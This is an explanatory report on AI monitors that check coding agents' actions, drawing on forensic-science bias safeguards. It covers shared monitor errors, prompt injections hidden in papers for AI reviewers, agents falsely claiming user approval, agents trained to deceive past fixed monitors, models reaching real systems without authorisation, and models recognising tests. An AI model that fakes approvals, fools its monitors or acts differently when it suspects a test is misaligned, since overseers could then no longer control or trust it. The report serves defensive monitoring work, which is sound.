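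The second checker often comes from the same product as the work it checks. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted AI reviews of AI-written code changes. Among the reviews it compared, about 89% of those by Copilot and 87% of those by OpenAI's Codex were of changes that the same product had written. The counts don't measure how accurate the reviews were, but many of them could have been affected by shared blind spots, and possibly by self-preference.

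Measuring shared errors normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute that uses pairs of opposite claims. In the branches case, an operator could ask two monitors separately whether "the user authorised this deletion" and whether "the user did not authorise this deletion". Exactly one claim is true, so if both monitors accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows what the user wanted. In the experiments, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the dataset. The method can't reveal the rest, because two monitors that consistently give the same wrong answer look the same as two that are right.

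### Checks that read different evidence

A second check can add protection by using different evidence, which may not include the misleading sentence that the first monitor read. A second copy of the same monitor would read that sentence too. In the branches case, an operator could combine three kinds of check.

| Check | What it reads | What it might catch | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
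| Action monitor | The user's messages and the delete command | A deletion that the user never requested | A vague request |
| Reasoning monitor | The agent's chain of thought | A plan to invent an approval | An agent that sincerely believes it has approval, or argues persuasively |
| Activation probe | The numbers the agent computes as it works | A pattern that went with deception in earlier examples | A situation unlike those examples |

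A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. It doesn't take text as input, so an agent can't persuade it with an argument or plant an instruction for it in a file.

An independent check can be useful even if it is quite poor. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and a probe misses half of them, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 8.5%. If the probe were replaced by a second monitor that also misses 17%, and the two monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss about 10%. This comparison assumes that the probe raises no more false alarms than the second monitor would, and a poor check may well raise more.

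There is some evidence that probes and text-based checks make different errors. *Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper on detecting harmful output, found that the errors of probes were uncorrelated with those of classifiers that read the text, and concluded that developers should combine the two.

Adding a second probe is probably no better than adding a second text monitor, because two probes may share errors as readily as two written verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models that answered in words with pairs of probes that read the same models' activations. In their tests, 13.3% of false claims got past both models, and 9.1% got past both probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). This doesn't contradict *Activation Monitoring*, because Gorbett and colleagues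 never paired a probe with a model that reads text. Their probes also read the activations of the models doing the judging, whereas a probe in a monitoring system would usually read those of the agent.

None of these experiments measured the correlation between an action monitor, a reasoning monitor and a probe on the same agent's work. Monitors that read different evidence can still make related errors. If the agent misunderstands "clean up old branches", its chain of thought will look sincere and a probe for deception will detect nothing. The action monitor might then misread the vague request the same way. A simple rule that requires user confirmation before any deletion on the shared server would catch this case because it doesn't depend on interpreting the request.

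### Passing a flag to the next reviewer

Monitoring systems often work in layers, like the one at OpenAI that starts with probes and ends with a person. Each layer can influence the next. Dror distinguishes two forms of this problem in the legal system. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people who should be working independently. In a bias snowball, each person influenced by that information also passes on a conclusion, so the next person receives both the original information and the earlier conclusions. For example, a DNA analyst may hear that an eyewitness identified the suspect, and a fingerprint examiner may then hear about both the eyewitness and the DNA result.

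In the branches case, the agent's false claim of approval cascades if it reaches the first monitor, then a second model that reviews the session later, and finally an engineer. It snowballs if the first monitor records "allowed, the user had approved" and the second model cites that record in its report. The engineer then sees three apparent sources for the approval, although all three rest on the agent's claim.

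A flag can snowball too. Suppose the first monitor is the one from the earlier example, which catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous. It flags a harmless deletion as "possible sabotage" and passes this description to an investigating model, which looks for signs of sabotage and agrees. How much the second opinion is worth depends on how the investigator reached it:

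- After the first flag alone, the chance that the action is dangerous is 8.3%.
- If an equally good investigator agrees independently, it rises to 89%.
- If the investigator always adopts the first monitor's view, it stays at 8.3%.

Readers who are told only that two models agreed can't tell the last two situations apart, so a report that includes the investigator's verdict should also state whether the investigator knew about the flag.

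Better still, the software can send the investigator the transcript with a neutral question, such as "Did the user authorise this command?", and withhold the first monitor's verdict, score and explanation until the investigator has recorded an answer. It can then compare the two judgments and send any disagreement to a person. Houston's examiners similarly consult only after the manager has recorded both conclusions. The investigator may still guess from receiving the case that something raised concern. An operator can weaken this hint by mixing in some cases that the first monitor did not flag.

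Full blinding takes a lot of work when transcripts are long, because an investigator who doesn't know where the problem might be has to read millions of words. A reasonable compromise is to tell the investigator where a suspicious command is, so they can start there, but not what the accusation is, provided that they can also read the surrounding material.

Blinding the investigator doesn't help catch dangerous actions that the first monitor missed. Finding those requires checking actions that the monitor allowed. In the example, 10 of the 98,911 allowed actions are dangerous, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. An operator with time for 1,000 extra checks would do better to use them on allowed actions that nobody can undo, such as permanent deletions.

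## What can be done about text written to attack the monitor?

Most forensic safeguards against bias protect examiners from information that nobody designed to fool them. A detective who mentions a confession may hope for a match, but seldom studies examiners' mistakes to decide how to word it. Criminals do sometimes plant evidence, but they can't change their fingerprints after an examiner rejects them. Whoever writes a transcript, by contrast, may know the monitor's rules, practise against them and try again after a refusal.

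### Where the forensic comparison weakens

A monitor's rules are often easy to get. Anthropic lets users print the default rules of its auto mode monitor, and OpenAI has published the code of Auto-review. This openness helps customers and outside researchers find faults, but it also helps attackers prepare.

Repeated attempts change what a miss rate means. Suppose a monitor wrongly allows 1% of harmful actions. If agents take those actions by accident, about one in 100 gets through. An attacker who makes *k* independent attempts, each with a chance *s* of success, succeeds at least once with probability

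1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* = 0.01, this reaches 63% after 100 attempts. The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from each failure and reuse whatever worked, so a miss rate measured on honest mistakes is a poor predictor of how often a monitor will miss a determined attacker. The same model may also guard thousands of companies, and its copies differ less from one another than human examiners do, so text that fools it in one place will probably fool it in others.

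Some forensic methods work better than others against text written to attack the monitor. Withholding text works whatever its author intended. Fixing the order of evidence protects less, because an attacker can write for the last stage, but a rule that later stages can't overturn an earlier block still helps. Blind verification hides the first monitor's verdict from the second, but if both read the attacker's text, it may mislead both.

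### Detecting feigned illness

Psychologists who assess people for courts and insurers have a problem much like the monitor's. Their evidence comes from someone with a stake in the result, who may fake or exaggerate symptoms to win compensation or avoid a trial. They call this malingering and look for it with validity tests.

Some validity tests measure performance. In a typical memory test, the person sees 50 pictures and later has to pick each one out of a pair. Someone who remembers nothing will get about 25 right by guessing, and has less than a 2% chance of getting 17 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. Many people who feign impairment don't score that low, so test designers often base the pass mark on patients with real injuries. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett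 and colleagues, 2008) used patients with mild to severe brain injuries for this purpose.

Other tests check for implausible answers to a questionnaire. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* describes several scales that do this in a widely used personality questionnaire. Some count symptoms that even psychiatric patients rarely report. Others count answers that match popular misconceptions about illness, or compare how often a person reports obvious versus subtle symptoms.

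These tests are useful but far from perfect. *Detection of Inadequate Effort on Neuropsychological Testing*, a meta-analysis of five performance tests, found an average miss rate of 31% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Individual tests can be much worse. *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* compared 57 adults who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with 151 people told to fake it. With pass marks that wrongly flagged at most 10% of the real patients, individual tests caught between 0% and 64.9% of the fakers. Combining the tests worked fairly well, as five or more unusually low results were rare among the real patients but identified about 58% of the fakers.

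People who feign symptoms may also have been coached. According to Rüsseler and colleagues, lawyers in brain injury cases routinely coach their clients on how to approach the tests. Aparcero and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Palo Alto University, combined 99 studies with 19,536 participants and found that teaching people about the illness did not help them evade detection, but teaching them how the questionnaire detects feigning did.

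The damage varied between scales. The table gives the effect size *g*, the difference, in standard deviations, between the average scores of feigners and honest people. The miss rates are estimates that assume normally distributed scores with equal spread and a 10% false-positive rate, which gives a miss rate of Φ(1.28 − *g*).

| Scale | What it counts | *g* without coaching | *g* with coaching on detection | Miss rate without coaching | Miss rate with coaching |
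|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Symptoms rare in the general population | about 2.0 | 1.19 | 24% | 54% |
| Fp | Symptoms rare even among psychiatric patients | about 1.4 | 1.29 | 44% | 50% |

The F scale is much better at catching people who know nothing about it, but slightly worse at catching people who know how it works. Similarly, an operator who compares two monitors only on attacks by uninformed people could choose the one that fails more often against an informed attacker.

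Test designers have responded by disguising the tests. *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)* (Omer and Braw, 2021) presents a memory test designed so that people would be less likely to recognise it as a check on their honesty. It separated feigners from honest participants adequately, though somewhat less well than an established test. Monitor operators could also keep some checks secret, though attackers would probably work out some of them eventually.

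Suspicion also causes errors. DiCiro and Sreenivasan imagine an expert who has found that every patient who reported both seeing and feeling a hallucination was faking. That expert may overlook a patient whose hallucinations come from alcohol, which can produce this symptom. A monitor instructed to treat every transcript as a possible attack could similarly start to dismiss real approvals from users.

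### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Academic peer review is a public example of a setting where people have written text to sway an AI judge. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for positive comments. Nikkei found 17 such papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Crouse's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (2025). Most were in computer science, and none had yet gone through formal peer review. One had been online since December 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. There may be others Nikkei didn't find, and the presence of the instructions doesn't show that they changed any review.

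The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called the practice scientific misconduct, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with AI, so in theory no AI would read the instructions. It argued that the practice was still misconduct, just as an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even though reviewers are not supposed to accept one.

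The leading machine learning conferences now have rules on this:

- ICML forbids any attempt at prompt injection. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, it can reject all of an author's submissions without review, even if some of the co-authors didn't know about the hidden text. ICML also screens papers with detectors. Since February 2026 it has spared authors whose hidden text only tries to reveal whether reviewers use AI.
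- The International Conference on Learning Representations treats a hidden request for a good review as attempted collusion. If the request works, ICLR holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. This was its policy for 2026, and its newer *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* deals with disclosing AI use and doesn't mention hidden text.
- The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems strictly prohibits prompt injection and other attempts to manipulate reviewing (NeurIPS (2026) puts this in its handbook for authors and reviewers).

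ICML then used hidden instructions itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added text to every submission that told any AI reviewer to include two particular phrases. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. People checked each suspicious review by hand. The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers.

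In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model with no special protection may obey text in a document it is supposed to be judging. However, the instructions were only to include two harmless phrases. Models might refuse more often if told to reverse a verdict, which is a much bigger request.

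Secrecy helps both organisers and authors. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) includes an interview with an author who had used a self-serving hidden prompt. In hindsight, the author thought that a neutral instruction would have been safer, but that any reviewer who noticed the instruction could easily get around it.

NeurIPS also planted instructions in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who said that such traps damage trust. Auer had rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Monitors can also blame the wrong party. If a file in the branches case contains an instruction to approve the deletion, someone has probably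 tried to interfere, but the monitor can't tell from the file alone whether the agent, the user or a stranger wrote it.

### Keeping attackers' text away from the monitor

Auto mode's monitor doesn't read tool outputs, but the agent does, and the agent may follow instructions planted in them. A misled agent may also pass the attacker's instruction to a helper agent, where it looks like a message from the user. Anthropic therefore checks these handovers in both directions. When an agent delegates a task, the monitor can still compare the task with the real user's messages and can block the delegation. When the helper finishes, the monitor reviews everything the helper did. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

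Removing all tool outputs also removes useful facts, and Anthropic has since restored a few of them in a safer form. Anthropic says the system now checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. It also shows the monitor the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. In the branches case, software could similarly report when someone last changed each branch, without passing on any human-written text. An attacker might still falsify a date, but could hardly use one to argue with the monitor.

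### Marking text as data and ranking its sources

Some monitors need to read untrusted text, such as the script that a command will run. The software can put markers around this text and tell the monitor to treat it as evidence, not as instructions. This takes little work and keeps all the evidence, but the monitor still reads the text and may be swayed by it. The warning may not work reliably, since in the earlier experiments, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard previous scores helped on some tasks but not on others.

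Developers can also train models to rank instructions by source. The company that deploys a model usually has the most authority, followed by the user, while web pages and files have none. Developers train the model on conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the one with more authority. The model should then ignore a command in a file without a reminder each time.

A monitor needs a slightly different ranking from an ordinary assistant, which should normally do what the user asks. The monitor should use the user's messages to decide what the user authorised, but it should not follow any instructions in them, especially when it is checking users for misuse.

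Markers and ranking are both designed to handle instructions, not false statements. If the agent writes that the user had already approved the deletion, the monitor can correctly treat the sentence as data and still accept it as true. In the earlier experiment on persuasion, this kind of text could win approval for forbidden actions. Labels help only if the monitor also treats the agent's claim as weak evidence that the user approved.

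### Screening with a separate detector

An operator can have another program check the text for planted instructions before the main model reads it. Auto mode does this for the agent and adds a warning when something looks suspicious.

When attacks are rare, most of the text a detector flags can be harmless. If 10 of a million tool outputs contain an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless text will catch nine attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Many of these false alarms could come from legitimate security documents that discuss such attacks. Adding a warning makes more sense here than blocking, because a mistaken warning does little harm. ICML can respond more strictly because it has only about 25,000 papers to screen, and people can examine the suspicious ones.

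Anthropic argues that its layers strengthen one another because an attack has to get past the detector, mislead the agent, and then produce an action that the monitor accepts. If each step independently failed to stop 10% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 would succeed. An attacker who can test text against the whole system will do better than that, because they can search for wording that passes every step.

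### Verdicts that quote their evidence

A monitor can invent evidence or misremember a long transcript. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) require a monitor that accuses an agent to name the behaviour, quote the record, and explain how the quotation supports the accusation. Ordinary software checks that the quoted words occur in the record. A separate model, the verifier, then assesses whether they support the accusation.

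The researchers removed parts of this check one at a time while training agents to answer questions by searching. The agents could also use a forbidden source that contained the answers. These are the results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the verifier:

| Version of the check | Valid reports rejected | Invalid reports approved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.79% | 1.92% |
| No software check of quotations | 2.47% | 50.63% |
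| No separate test of whether the quotation supports the accusation | 9.04% | 4.25% |
| No written reasoning by the verifier | 87.11% | 0% |

Software can match text easily, but without this step the verifier approved about half of the invalid reports. Agents trained with the complete check stopped using the forbidden source, while those trained without the matching step used it 99.86% of the time.

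Li and colleagues also prove that a verifier can make some errors without spoiling the training, if the errors are small enough and the penalties for deception are large enough. To meet the limit on errors, both rates in the table would have to be below 25%. But that limit applies to the largest error on any possible case, whereas the table gives averages, and an attacker will look for the worst case.

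Their monitor uses quotations as evidence against an agent. A monitor that approves commands needs them to show that the user gave permission. The software should then accept quotations only from the user's messages, because the agent's false claim of approval is also in the record and a quotation of it would pass a simple text match.

In one test from the same experiments, agents learned to get deception past a monitor that stayed fixed. The agents played professionals who had a hidden aim or had made a mistake, and a user questioned them. Deception fell at first and then rose sharply, as training rewarded whatever wording the monitor had missed. At the end, Qwen3-8B agents deceived the user 80.1% of the time. The figure was 7.2% with a monitor that kept learning and had to quote its evidence, and a smaller monitor that kept learning did about as well (5.6%).

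These were small models, and few deployed agents receive rewards for evading their monitor. But people who attack monitors can also keep the attacks that work. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

### Limiting retries and fixing some answers in advance

When auto mode's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control back to the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI also stops an agent after repeated refusals.

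Suppose an agent keeps trying to do something dangerous, and the monitor has a 17% chance of missing each attempt, independent of the others. That is auto mode's miss rate on overeager actions. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% within three tries and 98% within 20. A strict limit on attempts therefore helps a great deal, but it can't make up for a high miss rate.

Honest agents can also reach a limit on blocks. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session reaches 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. An operator who runs agents for days might prefer a limit on blocks per hour.

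In OpenAI's internal use, agents found an acceptable alternative after more than half of all refusals, presumably helped by the monitor's explanations. But the same explanations could teach a hostile agent what to change. A limit within one session also doesn't stop an attacker from practising in other sessions or on a private copy of the monitor.

An operator can bar the monitor from ever approving the most serious actions. Anthropic now designs its monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Under this rule, a claim of permission should make no difference, although the monitor still has to recognise that a command sends code or secrets out.

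### The July 2026 injection test

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test how well these defences work together. The company ran agents ten times through each of 72 scenarios in which outside material contained a planted instruction. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
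|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But the monitor had almost no failures to prevent. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to none could easily be chance. The test therefore mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks, and it gives very little information about what Anthropic's monitor contributed.

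The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about a monitoring system. Attacks succeeded about 69% less often with Auto-review than with full access. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, because full access removes both the sandbox and Auto-review.

Other details limit the comparison between the companies. The attackers had developed their text against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test, and did not adapt it to any of the systems they tested. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

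The planted instructions were meant to mislead the agent, and Anthropic's monitor never received them. The result of zero therefore doesn't measure how the monitor would respond to text aimed at it, such as a false approval in a message that appears to come from the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

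## How can operators tell whether a monitor is being swayed?

In daily work, operators usually don't learn the right answer, so it is hard to tell a swayed verdict from a sound one. Forensic laboratories have the same problem and test their examiners on cases with known answers. Their experience suggests that test results can depend as much on the test's design as on the examiners' skill.

### Tests that examiners know about

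Accredited laboratories have to test their staff regularly, and most use "open" proficiency tests, in which examiners know they are being tested. Error rates on firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major commercial provider, are usually 1% or less, and lawyers and experts often cite them in court. One reason to be wary of these figures, according to Scurich and Albright, is that the president of CTS has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

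The 2023 test described earlier, in which none of the four bullets came from the known gun, was a CTS test with a very different result. One bullet came from a plainly different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. The other three were much harder, and about 280 examiners gave these answers:

| Answer on the three hard bullets | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match (false) | 161 | 19.2% |
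| No match (true) | 272 | 32.4% |
| Inconclusive | 407 | 48.5% |

Scurich and Albright also find serious faults in the test. CTS accepted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer, so an examiner could pass without reaching a conclusion. Some researchers would exclude inconclusive answers, which raises the share of false matches to 37% on these counts (Scurich and Albright say up to 35%). The test kits also differed, although the bullets came from the same guns. One person who bought two kits judged that the marks supported definite conclusions in only one of them.

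The test itself also led some participants to assume that at least one bullet had to match, because tests usually include a match. Every correct answer was "no match", so the results don't measure how often examiners overlook real matches. For these reasons, 19.2% is not an estimate of the error rate in real cases, and neither is the usual 1%.

### Mock cases in ordinary work

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which also runs the blind verifications described earlier, slips mock cases into its examiners' normal work. Its quality staff invent the case details, package the evidence the way the police do, and submit requests in the names of real officers who have agreed to it.

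*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 such cases from December 2015 to June 2021, involving 570 determinations. The laboratory rated none of the results unsatisfactory. No examiner matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

But examiners often gave no definite answer where one existed. Neuman and colleagues report that 225 of 558 determinations (40.3%) were inconclusive. The 558 include 29 items that were too poor to compare, and without them the rate is 42.5%. Examiners were inconclusive on 31% of same-gun pairs and 74% of different-gun pairs. They correctly ruled out a match for only 37 of the 143 different-gun pairs, so a suspect whose gun had not fired the bullet would usually have remained under suspicion.

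The laboratory counted an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the quality of the evidence justified it, which is reasonable because the staff had deliberately included difficult material, such as bullets from guns that leave few useful marks. There were no false matches among the 143 different-gun pairs, but even if the pairs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-match rate of about 2%. The pairs came from only 51 cases, so the uncertainty is even larger.

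An AI monitor can have a record with no errors if it sends every hard case to a person, so its operator should report "unsure" verdicts separately and not count them as correct.

### Seeded cases for monitors

A seeded test case for a monitor works like Houston's mock cases. The operator copies a real transcript, replaces one action with a dangerous one, and sends the altered copy through the monitoring system with the ordinary traffic. In the branches case, the operator might copy a session in which a user asked to delete one finished branch, and change the command to delete all the shared ones. The software has to make sure the command never runs.

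Testing the monitor separately would be simpler, but it would not test the software that selects and labels the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a failure in transcript selection. The company had used AI agents to search for cases where Claude models had reached the internet during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts led it to three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Seeded cases in that set could have revealed the omission earlier.

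Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding known incidents again is a sensible check, but with only four, a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all of them one time in 16.

Houston aims for mock cases to make up 5% of its workload, which would be far too many for most monitors. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, a 5% target would add 5,000 fake dangerous actions and overwhelm the reviewers with false emergencies. A sample of 200 mock cases is enough to give a useful estimate of the monitor's miss rate. If it misses 20 of them, its miss rate on such cases is probably between 7% and 15%.

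The operator also has to check the test cases for mistakes. Hundl and colleagues report that every unexpected result in Houston's programme came from a mistake in preparing the sample. In one case, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to be pure cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

### Paired cases and the flip rate

A seeded case can reveal that a monitor missed something, but it doesn't reveal whether a particular sentence was to blame. For that, the operator needs pairs of transcripts with the same action and the same evidence about whether it is acceptable. Only the surrounding text differs. In the branches case, one version might include the agent's false claim that the user had approved, and the other might leave it out. The flip rate measures how often the difference matters:

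flip rate = pairs in which the verdict changes ÷ all pairs

Suppose an operator tests 200 pairs. Adding the claim changes 30 verdicts from "block" to "allow" and 4 from "allow" to "block". The flip rate is 34 ÷ 200, or 17%, and the net shift towards "allow" is 26 ÷ 200, or 13 percentage points.

Some of the 34 changes may be random noise, but noise should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. If the claim had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 4 would happen about six times in a million.

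Overall accuracy can hide this effect completely. This can happen if the user clearly requested the deletion in half of the pairs and did not authorise it in the other half, and the changes are spread evenly between the two halves.

| | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletions blocked | 90 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Authorised deletions blocked | 20 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
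| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The claim makes the monitor more lenient about everything, so it gains as many correct answers as it loses, but its miss rate rises from 10% to 23%. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all actions are acceptable, its accuracy would rise from about 80% to 93%, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would think the monitor had improved.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a monitor is good, because a monitor that blocks everything never changes its verdict. The operator also needs pairs in which the added text should change the verdict, such as a real message from the user saying "include the ones on the server". A good monitor would rarely change its verdict because of the agent's claim, but would nearly always change it because of the user's message. A third set of pairs could add harmless text as long as the claim, to check whether length alone affects the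 verdict.

The monitor also has to receive the text being varied. Anthropic's auto mode removes the agent's prose from the monitor's input, so a false claim there would produce a flip rate of zero, apart from noise. Its operators would learn more by varying text the monitor receives, such as a document the user pasted in or the branch names in the command.

Paired cases can also separate two kinds of miss. A monitor that overlooks an action will miss it with or without the excuse, while one that detects the action but accepts the excuse may miss it only when the excuse is present. In an early experiment with agents that had a hidden second task, METR found that most monitors were good at spotting behaviour unrelated to the main task, but quite often accepted an innocent explanation for it. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. Operators who compare flip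 rates between monitors should match thresholds in a similar way, because a monitor with a very lenient threshold blocks few actions, which leaves few blocks for an excuse to reverse.

### Miss rates on a public benchmark

Each of the 1,505 pairs in AutoMonitor-Bench contains two responses to the same request, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. The benchmark therefore measures whether a monitor can recognise bad behaviour. It doesn't measure a flip rate, which shows whether other text changes the monitor's verdict on the same behaviour.

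Yang and colleagues give detailed results for four of the 22 models. In one version of the test, the monitor only gave a verdict, and in another it also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported.

| Monitor | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with quotations | False-positive rate, verdict only | False-positive rate, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
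| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Asking for quotations reduced misses for all four monitors but made three of them flag many more acceptable responses, despite instructions to be conservative. Yang and colleagues suspect that the request encourages monitors to read too much into the text. In the earlier experiment where quotations worked well, software and a second model checked the quotations.

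The averages also hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. With the verdict-only instructions, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations, but 33% of the cases in which a misleading cue had swayed the answer under review. Yang and colleagues built those cases with their own flip test, keeping a wrong answer only if the model that wrote it had answered correctly without the cue.

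They also had to make some of the cases artificial. It is often impossible to tell whether a natural failure is cheating or incompetence, so they collected examples of cheating by adding prompts that tempted models to exploit a loophole. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the cases less typical. The false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary traffic, where most actions are more obviously harmless than the benchmark's acceptable responses. The models are fairly old and were chosen partly for their low cost. Two of the researchers received funding from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and a gift from Google, whose Gemini models were among those tested.

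### Comparing a monitor with people

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, measured whether people and the monitor noticed an obvious danger among routine requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The table shows how the testers and the monitor judged the same dangerous commands.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked it | 137 | 800 |
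| Monitor allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The monitor stopped 89.0% of the commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%, and only the testers got worse as requests accumulated. The testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, so having them check everything it allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is strong evidence that the monitor was better than these testers at noticing blatant dangers. But the testers were not protecting their own work, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also reports no false-positive rate for the monitor or the testers, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment also did not test whether a persuasive excuse could change the monitor's verdict. A gap of 800 to 6 is far too large to be chance, but Anthropic ran the experiment to support a decision about its own product,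 so an independent repeat would be useful.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for different work. A model graded the harm, and the transcripts could have swayed it.

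### Retesting with cases the developer has never seen

Once a developer has fixed a monitor's failures, the same cases are no longer a fair test. In a two-week project with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real programming transcripts and shared the ones that got past auto mode's monitor. Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo therefore tested the improved monitor on held-out attacks that Anthropic never received.

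On the retest, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, it would now miss about 60 of those and about 18 that it had caught before, or 78 in total. The reported fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, covers both the held-out attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, so it doesn't purely measure how well the improvements work on new attacks. However, the held-out results suggest that most of the gain carries over.

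Anthropic doesn't report false-positive rates alongside the miss rates, so some of the gain could have come from making the monitor stricter. It also warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could be higher or lower. An honest agent's mistakes may be less blatant than an attack and harder to spot, and a real attacker could keep adapting after the retest.

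### Can a model recognise a test?

Synthetic cases can also be recognisable as tests. By the end of 2018, Houston's staff had completed 861 mock cases that were meant to pass as real, and they recognised 51 of them, or about 6%. (Hundl and colleagues give a total of 901, which includes 40 blind verifications that the examiners knew about.) The clues included handwriting on forms that was too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

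It matters whether people recognize a test because they may take more care when they do. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on open tests. Houston gives staff a gift card for spotting a mock case and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. Staff also have to explain what gave the mock case away, which helps the quality staff make better ones.

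Both the monitor and the agent it watches might recognise a test. The monitor might notice that a dangerous command doesn't fit the rest of a transcript and become more suspicious than usual. In a live test, the agent might realise it is being tested and behave well. The monitor would then have little misbehaviour to catch, and what remained would come from agents that hadn't noticed the test, which may also be the worst at hiding misbehaviour.

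Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with an AI model, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as observing that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

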